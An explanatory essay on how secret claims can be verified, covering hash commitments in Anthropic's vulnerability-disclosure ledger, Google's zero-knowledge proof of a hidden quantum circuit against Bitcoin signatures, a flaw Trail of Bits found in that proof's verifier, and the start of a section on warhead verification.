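By July the flaw itself was no longer worth hiding. The remaining secret was how Google had noticed the attackers' preparations. Knowing this could presumably have helped the attackers hide better next time, which is a plausible reason for silence, but outsiders can't test it. They also can't tell whether Google wrote down its suspicions before the fix or pieced the story together afterwards, though Google could have shown which without revealing anything sensitive.

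### Sealing a file with a hash

Suppose that in early June Google's analysts had written a memo describing the clues and the likely target. Call the memo $m$, and let $r$ be a long random number that Google keeps with it. Google feeds both into a public hash function $H$ and publishes the result,

$$c = H(m, r).$$

To open this commitment later, Google publishes $m$ and $r$. Anyone can run $H$ on them and compare the answer with $c$.

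A commitment has to be binding, meaning its author can't open it to a different message. To cheat, Google would need two memos with the same hash, one naming SQLite and the other naming a different program. It could prepare both before publishing anything, so the scheme's security depends on how hard it is to find any two inputs with the same hash. For a good hash function with an output of $n$ bits, this takes about $2^{n/2}$ attempts, or $2^{256}$ for a 512-bit output, which is more than any computer will ever complete.

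A commitment must also be hiding, so that nobody can work out $m$ from $c$. Nobody can feasibly reverse a good hash function, but anyone can hash a guess at $m$ and compare the result with $c$. The formula includes $r$ to prevent this. If the memo had consisted of the sentence "The target is SQLite" and Google had hashed it without $r$, the attackers could have hashed the same sentence with the names of ten thousand popular programs and looked for a match, which would take a laptop less than a second. Chainlink's introductory guide, *Commitment Scheme*, warns of this kind of guessing. If $r is a random 256-bit number, the attackers would also have to guess $r$, which isn't feasible.

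A long and detailed memo is harder to guess, so leaving out $r$ matters less, but including it takes almost no effort. In the software library metamorphic_log, *MetamorphicLog.Commitment* mixes 32 random bytes into every message it seals.

### Anthropic's ledger

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable of attacking software that the company kept it from general release. It gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. More than 99% of all the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic's researchers couldn't describe them without helping attackers. They acknowledged that this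 made some of their claims hard to verify.

The researchers published hashes of 15 documents instead. The documents included attacks on web browsers and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. They acknowledged in a footnote that the hashes prove Anthropic had certain files in April but don't prove what was in them, and that the files "could be empty".

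In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" without learning how often the model raised false alarms. Opening all 15 files would not reveal that rate, because Anthropic had chosen which files to seal.

In May Anthropic went further and published a dashboard with running totals and a ledger of sealed findings. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quoted its first total of 1,596 flaws reported to open-source projects as of 22 May. Each ledger entry at first shows only a hash and a date. After Anthropic has told the people who maintain the project's code, the entry also shows the flaw's severity. The project's name and the sealed file appear only when the time allowed for a fix has run out.

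The ledger doesn't appear to use a random value. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the contents of each sealed file, including the project, a title, a description, several dates and a severity rating, but no $r$. Each file does contain an identifier with eight seemingly random characters, which Anthropic withholds until the entry opens. If those come from an alphabet of 32 characters, there are about a trillion possibilities, and good hardware could probably try them all in hours. But the guesser would also need the exact wording of the title and description, so the entries are probably safe in practice as long as nobody guesses that wording.

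### Opening three entries

One entry that Anthropic has opened concerns Temporal, a program that companies use to run long chains of automated tasks. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), a user in one part of a shared system could change or delete another part's work. A reader can verify the entry by downloading the sealed file, running the SHA-3-512 hash function on it and comparing the result with the published hash, which begins 6f2009. The check works only on the compact version of the file, because the indentation shown on the web page would change the hash.

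A match shows that Anthropic hasn't altered the file since it computed the hash, but not that the flaw was real. According to the entry, Anthropic found the flaw by reading code and had not yet reproduced it, so the file includes no working demonstration. The flaw's public number, CVE-2026-5199, and the existence of a fix are better evidence that it was real.

Claude originally rated the flaw critical, but the November dashboard lists it as low. The sealed file contains the original rating, so nobody can replace it unnoticed.

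The dates are a bigger problem. The same details are public for two other Anthropic entries: *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* (2026), about a set of smart-card tools, and *ANT-2026-ZQ8AY22X · craftcms/cms*, about a program for running websites.

| Project | Reported to maintainers | Fix released | Hash committed | Entry opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft CMS | 18 February | 18 February | 8 May | 20 May |
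| OpenSC | 3 March | 29 March | 9 April | 17 August |
| Temporal | 8 May | 15 April | 8 May | 20 May |

In all three cases the fix came before the hash. Anybody could have read Temporal's fix in April, worked out what had been wrong and sealed a description of it in May, so the hash can't show that Anthropic knew about the flaw first. OpenSC has better evidence. The security firm Trail of Bits reported that flaw 26 days before the fix, and the maintainers can check their own records for the report. Anthropic's file dates the Temporal discovery to 22 March, but the company didn't tell the maintainers until after the fix, so its claim to have known earlier rests on its own records.

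The entries for Craft CMS and Temporal have another problem. Their opening date is two days before Anthropic announced the dashboard, so the public probably received each hash together with the file it was supposed to hide. A hash is useful only if someone outside the company sees it before the file is released.

Three entries are too few to judge the ledger by, and it has grown a great deal since May. But these aren't isolated cases. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, pointed to the Temporal entry in June as one of several whose patches predated Anthropic's report. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 such cases by September, in which maintainers or other researchers had apparently found the flaws independently.

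### What the totals cover

Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on its dashboard of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still cited the same figures for reported and patched flaws.

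The 94.2% figure is partial evidence against the complaint about false alarms, but it covers only a sixth of the candidates. That sixth isn't a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes flaws that seem critical or highly severe. "Valid" also includes flaws already reported and flaws the maintainers are unlikely to fix. 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without outside review.

Reports that skip the review may be much less reliable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes the 45 reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received through Glasswing. He had analysed 34 by early November, and judged that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. This is one project with one strict maintainer, so it doesn't refute the firms' 94.2% figure, but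 it suggests that the figure shouldn't be applied to reports the firms haven't seen.

The severity ratings need similar care. Anthropic reports that the firms agreed exactly with Claude's rating 88% of the time, but they accepted only 170 of its 302 critical ratings. Maintainers were more sceptical still. Among the findings that both had rated by September, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% critical or high, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Anthropic attributes the gap to projects having their own rules for rating severity, which Claude doesn't have access to. The maintainers may also know better which parts of their code an attacker can reach.

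Most of the ledger's 7,349 entries are still sealed. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), only 217 are marked as fixed, while the dashboard counts 629 patched flaws. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing the technical details, to give users time to install it. This explains part of the gap, but doesn't seem to explain all of it. The dashboard already counted 421 patched flaws when Garrity examined it around the start of September, and the 45 days had run out for those by November. At least 204 of them were still not marked as fixed, unless Anthropic had since reclassified some. Anthropic may have extended the wait for certain flaws, or the ledger may be out of date.

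Outsiders can't always find a patch they look for. In October Anthropic published attacks that an unreleased model had developed against five major products. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) reported that Google credited Anthropic's researchers and Claude in its release notes for some of the Chrome fixes, which is good independent confirmation. Anthropic also said Google had fixed a flaw that let a thief copy data from a locked Android phone, but The Hacker News, a security news site, couldn't find that fix in the public records.

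In November, Anthropic lowered three totals, including the number of reported flaws, after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates of its own. It explains the change on the dashboard's information page. A company that only wanted impressive numbers could have left the totals alone, although outsiders would have had trouble finding the duplicates because the entries were sealed.

### How to be right ten times out of ten

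A ledger can mislead even if every seal in it is genuine. Suppose a forecaster wants to appear able to predict ten events, each of which will either happen or not. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations of outcomes. She writes each combination in a separate file, seals each file with its own random number and publishes all 1,024 hashes. After the events, she opens the one file that got all ten right. Its hash matches and its date is genuine. Someone guessing by coin toss would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing as well. If she thinks a perfect score looks suspicious, she can instead open one of the ten files that got nine right.

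This is selective opening, and it fools only people who don't know about the other files. Anyone who has seen all 1,024 hashes knows that one of the files had to contain a perfect forecast. The forecaster can avoid this by publishing the hashes on many websites under many names. The hiding property then helps her, because nobody can tell from the hashes that the files contradict one another.

A security agency could use the same trick more easily. The forecaster has to wait for events before she knows which file to open, but an agency that seals a hundred predictions of attacks that never happen can open any of them and take credit for preventing the attack. Claims about software flaws are less open to this trick, because the code either has the flaw or doesn't, and someone other than the finder can check.

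The open part of a ledger can look better than the rest even if nobody cheats. Anthropic's real findings tend to get patched, which leads to their opening. When Anthropic retracts a false finding or marks one as a duplicate before opening it, only the hash and date remain visible. Of the 7,349 entries, 1,654 are duplicates and 419 are withdrawn, together making up 28% of the ledger. Keeping these entries visible is a safeguard because outsiders can count them. But outsiders usually can't see whether Anthropic withdrew an entry because the flaw was imaginary, somebody else had reported it first, or an edit to the file had produced a new hash.

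### Closing the gaps

One remedy is for the author to announce the number of files beforehand and for everyone to count an unopened file as a failure. The forecaster's record then becomes one success in 1,024. If outsiders applied this rule to Anthropic's whole ledger, they would count 217 successes in 7,349, or about 3%, which would be unfair because maintainers still have time to fix many of the flaws. It makes more sense to count only the entries whose deadline has passed.

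A fixed count also doesn't cover findings that never enter the ledger. Anthropic lists those it has reported or plans to report, so more than 30,000 candidates have no entry. Many of them are presumably worthless. But if a computer sealed every candidate as soon as a model produced it, before anyone knew whether it was any good, Anthropic couldn't choose which ones to include. Hashes are short, so 38,000 of them would easily fit on a memory stick.

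Requiring sealed entries to be opened by a deadline takes another decision away from their author. Project Zero currently publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not anyone has fixed it. Anthropic's deadlines are less strict. In June, Garrity found ten unopened entries past the company's 90-day limit and another 168 due within a month. By November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026), Anthropic was giving maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that had already passed the limit.

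Such leniency is reasonable because opening an entry too early gives attackers an unpatched flaw. But delay is also dangerous, and Anthropic now thinks a flaw one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. So for flaws it reports from January 2027, it will cut the limit to 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* still allows a 14-day extension on request and lets Anthropic adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances. A stricter system would hold the files in escrow and release them on the due date unless an outside reviewer agreed to a delay. Withdrawn entries could go to the reviewer alone. If a secret never becomes safe to publish, a zero-knowledge proof like the one Google used for a hidden quantum attack would make opening it unnecessary.

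Neither a fixed count nor a compulsory opening prevents backdating. Anthropic states that the "date committed" comes from its own records and may be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Garrity noted in September that the ledger had received only two bulk updates, so an entry's recorded opening date may also differ from the day it became publicly readable.

An outside timestamp would solve this. The author sends the hash to an independent service, which adds the time, signs both and returns them. The service never receives the file. An author with thousands of hashes can put them in a list and send a single hash of the list, so the service doesn't have to sign each one. If each list also includes the hash of the one before, nobody can later add an entry to an earlier list without changing every list that follows.

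Anthropic already has most of what it needs. It publishes a checksum of the dashboard's data with every dated version, the 2 November version being revision 40. Anyone who saved that checksum at the time can detect later changes to the data. Having an independent service sign and timestamp each checksum would be better, because the scheme wouldn't depend on someone having saved a copy. But a timestamp proves only that a file existed by a certain date, and all 1,024 of the forecaster's files could have genuine timestamps.

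### Knowing a flaw and stopping an attack

Suppose an entry passes every test. An outside service timestamped its hash in June, the maintainers released a fix in August, and Anthropic then revealed a file that matches the hash and correctly describes the flaw they fixed. This is strong evidence that Anthropic knew about a real weakness before the public did. It doesn't show whether an attacker had found the same weakness or would have done so. It also doesn't show that Anthropic's report led to the fix, since the maintainers may have discovered the flaw themselves in July. Checking that would require the maintainers' own records.

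Flaws that several people found independently give a rough idea of what might have happened otherwise. If maintainers and other researchers keep finding the same flaws as Claude, attackers with similar tools presumably do too, which strengthens the case for fixing them quickly. The 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them are evidence of this overlap.

But a flaw can be found without ever being exploited. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 publicly numbered flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. Garrity takes this as a sign that the findings matter less than Anthropic suggested, but it could also mean that the fixes arrived in time. To tell which is right, researchers would need a comparable set of flaws that nobody had fixed, and no responsible company would leave flaws unfixed for that purpose.

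Google claimed to have stopped a particular attack, a claim Anthropic did not make in its ledger. To support it, a sealed and timestamped file would have needed to include the traces the attackers left as well as a description of the SQLite flaw. Someone independent of Google would also have had to read those traces and agree that they pointed to this flaw and to people who were about to use it.

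## Google's zero-knowledge proof of a hidden quantum attack

Others can't check a sealed file until its author opens it, and some files may have to stay sealed for years. In March 2026, Google's quantum computing group had a secret of this kind, a method that would let a future quantum computer break the signatures that protect Bitcoin using far fewer computing resources than earlier methods. To convince people without revealing the method, the group published a zero-knowledge proof that it had one.

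### What Google claimed

A Bitcoin owner signs payments with a secret number $k$. The matching public key is $Q = kG$, where $G$ is a fixed point on a curve called secp256k1, and $kG$ means $G$ added to itself $k$ times using the curve's rule for adding points. Anyone who has $k$ can compute $Q$ quickly. Working back from $Q$ to $k$ would take an ordinary computer about $2^{128}$ steps, so the signatures are safe for now. But Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could find $k$ from $Q$ quickly.

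The size of the computer needed depends mainly on the number of logical qubits and the number of Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are the computer's working memory, and each consists of hundreds of physical qubits that correct one another's errors. A Toffoli gate is an operation that flips one bit if two others are both 1. Toffoli gates are slow to run on quantum hardware, so their number largely determines the running time. A circuit is a list of such operations.

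Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimate that breaking one key takes no more than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. A second version needs up to 1,450 qubits but only 70 million gates. Among earlier designs, the one with the fewest gates needed about 200 million gates and more than 2,200 qubits. Another needed only 1,100 qubits but over 100 billion gates.

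Google's team had always published its circuits in full, including those for breaking RSA, another widely used kind of encryption, but this time it withheld them. Babbush and colleagues compared the circuits to an unpatched software flaw, and one that is particularly slow to fix, because a cryptocurrency may need years to replace its signatures. They also thought that publishing nothing would be dangerous, since people who overestimate the resources an attack requires may put off preparing for it.

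Publishing the numbers without evidence was also risky, because a currency depends on public confidence and an unsupported claim that somebody can nearly break it may do damage even if it is false. In the blog post *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that Google had engaged with the US government before publishing. They also urged other research teams to adopt the same method.

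Google's announcement included two of the five parts of an averted-catastrophe claim, that the threat was real and that the secrecy was needed, though Google did not claim to have averted anything. The proof covered only part of the first claim.

Researchers had tried the technique before on a smaller scale. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) describes two projects supported by the agency, which funds research for the US military. A team led by the company Galois took about eight minutes to convince another party that a program for converting Game Boy Advance images had a known flaw. A team led by Trail of Bits proved that it could open a smart lock without showing how. As far as Babbush and colleagues could tell, earlier work had tried the method only on flaws somebody had already reported, while they were using it to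 announce a new attack.

### Testing a circuit that nobody may see

Most of the attack's computation consists of adding points on the curve, so Google's proof covers a circuit that does one such addition. For the low-qubit version, Google proved that it has a circuit with a particular hash, and that this circuit uses at most 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 17 million total operations and gives the right answer on 9,024 test inputs.

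An ordinary computer can't normally simulate a quantum circuit of this size. It can here because adding points is ordinary arithmetic, and because Google used only operations that a normal computer can follow when it starts from one definite input. (It also helps that a circuit is a file. Proving something about a physical object, such as a warhead, is a different problem.)

The program that checks the circuit is public. It takes the secret circuit as its input and does four things:

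1. It computes the circuit's hash and publishes it as a commitment.
2. It feeds the circuit into a second hash function, which can produce as much output as needed, and turns that output into 9,024 test inputs.
3. It runs the circuit on each input and compares the result with the correct sum.
4. It counts the qubits and gates, and stops with an error if they exceed the stated limits.

The second step takes the inputs from a hash of the circuit, which prevents Google from choosing easy ones. Any change to the circuit changes all the inputs unpredictably. A sceptic could have chosen the inputs instead, but then everyone else would have had to trust that the sceptic wasn't working with Google. Cryptographers call replacing the sceptic with a hash function the Fiat–Shamir heuristic.

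The circuit doesn't have to be perfect, because Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the additions go wrong. Google set the limit at 1%. If a circuit is wrong on more than 1% of all possible inputs, its chance of passing every test is at most

$$(1 - 0.01)^{9024} \approx 2^{-130}.$$

This is more than a live sceptic would need, since testing such a circuit once on 500 fresh inputs would catch it more than 99% of the time. But a cheat can run the hash function in private as often as he likes, making a trivial change to a bad circuit each time to get a new set of inputs, until the circuit passes. The forecaster who sealed 1,024 predictions and opened only the correct one used much the same trick. Google guards against this by making the number of attempts needed impractically large.

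| Share of inputs the circuit gets wrong | Chance of passing all 9,024 tests |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.5% | about 1 in $2^{65}$ |
| 1% | less than 1 in $2^{130}$ |

The defence works at 1% but not at much lower error rates. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest to build more efficient circuits, which used the same kind of test. Entrants could vary a harmless 48-bit number inside their circuit and search for a version that happened to pass. By the formula above, someone who tried all $2^{48}$ versions could hide an error rate of up to about 0.37%. The contest's circuits are public, so Long and colleagues could retest a sample of them on 50,000 other inputs. Outsiders can't do this with Google's circuits, so they should rely only on the 1% limit.

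An attacker could tolerate a 1% error rate per addition. A full attack needs 28 additions, so if the errors simply added up, about a quarter of attempts would fail. The attacker would detect a failure immediately by computing $kG$ and comparing it with the public key, and could run the attack again.

### Proving that a program ran

Only Google could run the checking program on the secret circuit, so it still had to show that it had done so honestly. It used a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program on hidden input and produces a proof of the output. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two private numbers. If the published output is 5, the proof shows that the program ran and produced 5, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

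The virtual machine records the state of a simulated processor after every instruction, and each line of this record must follow from the previous one by fixed rules. The claim that the program ran correctly therefore becomes a very long list of small equations between neighbouring lines. Checking a few lines at random would probably miss a single false one, so the software first encodes the record so that one false line corrupts a large share of the entries. A modest number of random checks will then almost certainly expose cheating.

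Google's record ran to billions of steps. The virtual machine, SP1, cut it into pieces of about four million instructions and proved each piece separately. It then proved that all those proofs were valid and compressed them into one. The compressed proof wasn't guaranteed to hide the circuit, so SP1 wrapped it in a Groth16 proof, which is guaranteed to hide it. Google published the final proof with the circuit's hash, the limits and a verification key that identifies the checking program, so anyone can check the proof without Google's help.

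Groth16 itself depends on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge Google's proof of a quantum attack. Babbush and colleagues call this "a practical irony". No such computer exists, so the proof is sound today. A reader in twenty years might need evidence that the proof was made before such computers existed, which an independent timestamp could provide.

### From one addition to nine minutes

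The proof shows that one addition takes at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The headline figure of 90 million for the whole attack follows from that limit with a few lines of arithmetic.

Shor's algorithm works here with two numbers of 256 bits each, or 512 bits in total. Handling one bit at a time would take 512 additions. Google's design handles 16 bits at a time, which reduces this to 32. The price is that the computer must look up the right point in a table of $2^{16}$ entries, and each addition needs three such lookups, at about $2^{16}$ Toffoli gates each. Google also replaces the first addition with a lookup and leaves out the last three in exchange for more work on an ordinary computer afterwards. That leaves 28 additions, so the total is

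$$(2{,}700{,}000 + 3 \times 2^{16}) \times 28 \approx 81 \text{ million},$$

which is below the stated 90 million. The low-gate version has a proved limit of 2.1 million gates per addition and comes to about 64 million, below the stated 70 million. Each version also needs 16 more qubits to hold its place in the table, which brings them to 1,191 and 1,441.

The zero-knowledge proof doesn't cover this calculation, but that hardly matters because a specialist can check it on paper. The formula is public and relies on methods that other researchers had already used, and the headline figure leaves a margin of about 10% for the small overheads that the formula leaves out.

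The estimates of physical size and speed depend on further assumptions. Babbush and colleagues calculated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could break a key in about nine minutes. They assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits with four neighbours each, one error per thousand operations, and a control system that reacts within 10 microseconds. If each gate takes 15 microseconds, which is 50% longer than the reaction time, 70 million gates take 1,050 seconds, or about 18 minutes. The machine could do half the work before receiving the public key, so the remaining work would take about nine minutes.

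The nine-minute estimate attracted attention because Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment. A thief with such a machine could intercept a payment, work out the key and redirect the money before the payment was recorded. But the low-qubit circuit would take 12 minutes, and a control system that reacted in 20 microseconds would double either figure. Some other designs of quantum computer are a hundred to a thousand times slower. These estimates are the engineering judgement of people who build such machines, and nobody has yet built one nearly large enough to test them.

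The proof also does not help anyone estimate when such a machine will exist. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the more efficient circuits, wrote that June that one could plausibly arrive within years, with a probability above 10% but not above 50%.

### A valid proof of an impossible circuit

In mid-April Trail of Bits published its own proof, for a circuit that beat Google's on every measure, with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. Google's verification software accepted the proof, even though no such circuit can exist. Without Toffoli gates a circuit can copy, flip and swap bits, but it can't multiply two unknown numbers, and adding points requires multiplication.

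Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had found bugs in the checking program. It didn't reject malformed instructions, and some of these acted as Toffoli gates without being counted. His circuit actually contained almost six million Toffoli gates. The program also allowed him to erase bits in a way that a quantum computer can't. The cryptography correctly proved that the checking program had run to the end without reporting an error.

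A claim of zero gates would have made any expert suspicious, but Ryan could have chosen another number. If he had reported 1.9 million, the result would have looked like an ordinary improvement on Google's, and the proof would have been indistinguishable from a genuine one. Someone who wanted to frighten Bitcoin owners could have used the same bugs to forge such a proof.

Until Google fixed the bugs, its proof showed only that it had either a good circuit or a file that exploited them. Hardly anyone would have suspected Google of exploiting the bugs, but ruling that out still required trusting Google, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

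Google patched the program quickly, and Trail of Bits wrote that the scientific claims were unaffected. The version of the paper dated 17 April has a different verification key from the one Ryan attacked, as expected after a change to the program. The hashes of the two circuits also changed. Babbush and colleagues explain that they now hash the circuit files directly instead of a processed version, and that the circuits are the same. This is believable, and the old hashes still work with the old software. But nobody can tell from the hashes alone that the old and new ones come from the same circuits. Google could have shown this with one more zero-knowledge proof.

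Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and proof software instead of the opinions of scientists. This trust is easier to test, provided outsiders can read the code. Ryan said he could find the bugs only because Google had published a well-documented simulator and clear instructions for generating proofs. If Google had kept the checking program secret along with the circuit, the bugs would probably still be there.

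### Two months of secrecy

At the start of June, two months after Google's announcement, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) described circuits that need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher, who works at Inria, France's national computer science institute, had no access to Google's circuits. He also released the code that builds his own.

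| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, low-qubit (proved limit) | 1,175 | 2.70 million |
| Schrottenloher, low-qubit | 1,192 | 2.39 million |
| Google, low-gate (proved limit) | 1,425 | 2.10 million |
| Schrottenloher, low-gate | 1,446 | 1.86 million |
| Contest, version suited to the full attack | 1,162 | 1.68 million |

Google's figures are upper limits, so its actual circuits may be slightly cheaper than the table suggests.

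This strongly supported Google's estimate, because a reader who worried that the patched checking program might have more bugs could now download a circuit of about the same size and test it. The claim that Google had its own circuits in March still depends on the zero-knowledge proof, but there is now little reason to doubt it.

In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) congratulated Schrottenloher and explained how he had probably done it. The most resource-intensive part of adding points is a kind of multiplication. Four months before the announcement, Google's researchers had published a new way to multiply using less memory, in a paper on an unrelated quantum algorithm. That paper gave the main idea to anyone who read it with elliptic curves in mind. Circuits share their basic parts, so hiding one improvement properly would have required hiding the others too. Gidney and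 his colleagues knew this and hadn't expected the secret to last the year.

Eigen Labs, a blockchain technology company, launched the contest on 30 May, using the verifier that Google had published. More than a hundred people took part, most of them using AI coding agents. By 26 July, the best entry needed 1,151 qubits and 1.30 million Toffoli gates. The product of these two numbers is less than half of Google's figure, which is the comparison that headlines reported.

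Long and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. The contest circuit adds a point that its designer knows in advance, whereas Google's design has to fetch the point from a table during the attack. They therefore built a version of the contest circuit that also fetches the point, and that version is listed in the table above. Its gate count includes the table lookups, which the counts in the other rows exclude, so in that respect the comparison puts the contest circuit at a disadvantage. However, it gives a wrong answer on about 0.19% of inputs, while Schrottenloher's circuits made no errors in tests on 10,000 inputs. Long and colleagues present Google's numbers only as context.

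According to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026), the researchers also stressed that their circuits are not an attack, because the circuits leave out error correction and much of Shor's algorithm. Later entries have kept lowering the resource counts, with one using fewer than a million Toffoli gates and another only 813 qubits. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, October 2026) examines an 893-qubit circuit that stayed within Google's gate limit.

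### Why Gidney gave up on the method

Gidney, who co-wrote Google's paper, describes the proof as a compromise. He had meant to publish the circuits as usual, but met resistance. By June he had concluded that "we should just publish openly", for three reasons.

He thinks that announcing a solution and refusing to share it is a good way to draw attention. Few people work on quantum computing, and he guessed that wide publicity could multiply the number working on a problem by a hundred. He says the contest was a direct consequence of the paper, which supports his view. But publishing the circuits would also have attracted people, and would have given them the answer on the first day. His argument shows that such a secret won't last, and it is a reason against publishing the proof mainly when the alternative is saying nothing.

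He also argues that just knowing a solution exists can be a great help. He cites George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Google's statement revealed the exact size of the circuits as well as their existence. Babbush and colleagues admit that it also disclosed two design choices, which they thought would not surprise any expert. Trail of Bits worked out from the qubit count that, if Google used a familiar method of division, it must have avoided a known overhead of 512 qubits. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because the hint is in the claim that Google made public.

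Gidney's remaining worry is coercion. A proof that hides the method still reveals who knows it, and criminals or a government could force those people to talk. He wrote that it would be "idiotic" to publish such a proof once working quantum computers exist. The proof carries more of this risk than staying silent, which wouldn't identify anyone, or publishing the method, which would leave no secret to extract. The risk was small in 2026 because there was no machine that could run a stolen circuit.

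Babbush and colleagues wanted defenders to know what resources an attack would really require, and the public to have good reason to believe the estimate, without giving attackers the circuits. The estimate held up, and so did the evidence for it once Google had fixed the bugs. But the circuits stayed secret for only two months, while Google's own target for moving to new cryptography is 2029. No attacker could have used them in those two months anyway, so the secrecy achieved very little, and it kept other researchers from checking or improving the circuits directly.

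This is only one case, though, and an unfavourable one for secrecy, since the main idea was already in print. A secret could last longer where outsiders have no such clue. There is slight evidence of this from the contest. According to Long and colleagues, no entry used the key technique until Schrottenloher had published it, although the contest was then only a few days old. Google could prove mathematically that the threat was real, but whether secrecy was needed was a judgement about how soon other people would have the same idea, and Google's own researchers disagreed about it.

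### A warning without a proof

On 2 December 2026, the NSA and other US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". They did not name the systems, and the public had no way to check the warning. The next day Google said that from March 2027 its Chrome browser would stop trusting website certificates from authorities that sign them with P-256, another widely used elliptic curve. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, notes that Google didn't explain why it had picked P-256 and that the rumours of a break were unconfirmed.

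According to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026), the agencies judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat, and eight large companies, including Google and Anthropic, backed a similar statement. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had not received the findings but understood that they included a substantial advance against at least one system using ordinary computers.

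There may be good reasons for saying so little. A practical method would be dangerous as soon as it leaked, because everyone has an ordinary computer. Naming the system would also give other researchers the kind of hint that worries Gidney. But this secrecy means that even a browser maker has to trust what agencies and competitors say.

If the discovery lets somebody recover real keys, Mozilla could use a simpler test than Google's. It could generate a new key pair, publish or send only the public half, and ask the discoverers for the secret half. A correct answer would show that they can break the system without revealing how. This test wouldn't work if the discovery only reduces the computing resources an attack needs and the attack is still out of reach. The discoverers would then need a proof about those resources, as Google provided in March.

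## Nuclear warheads: proving facts about an object nobody may look inside

Google's hidden circuit was a file, so a public program could test it. With a seized weapon, somebody has to take measurements and record them, and a proof about the recorded measurements can't show that they describe the weapon. Arms-control researchers have worked on an extreme form of this problem, in which an inspector must confirm that a sealed container holds a real nuclear warhead, but the owner can't let her learn how the warhead is built.

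Treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. The New START treaty of 2010 limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, but according to MIT News it had no provisions for monitoring the thousands of weapons that would come out of deployment. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, noted in the same article that a country can put such warheads into storage instead of destroying them.

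A treaty requiring countries to destroy warheads would give them a reason to hand over fakes and keep the real ones. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) distinguish two kinds of fake in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*. An isotopic hoax has the right shape but a cheaper material, such as reactor-grade plutonium in place of weapons-grade. A geometric hoax contains the right materials in a useless shape, such as rough slabs of plutonium instead of precisely made shells.

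For years the favoured solution was an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead, hides the data and shows the inspector only a green or red light. Neither side has much reason to trust it, because the warhead's owner, or host, may have rigged it to show green for a fake, and the inspector may have hidden something in it that copies the data. Vavrek and colleagues think nobody may ever be able to prove such a device free of hidden functions.

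The device also needs a rule for what counts as a warhead. If the rule is a list of properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, the host knows exactly which fakes will pass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston made this point in 2012 in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. They preferred to compare each item with a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine.

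### A reading that reveals nothing

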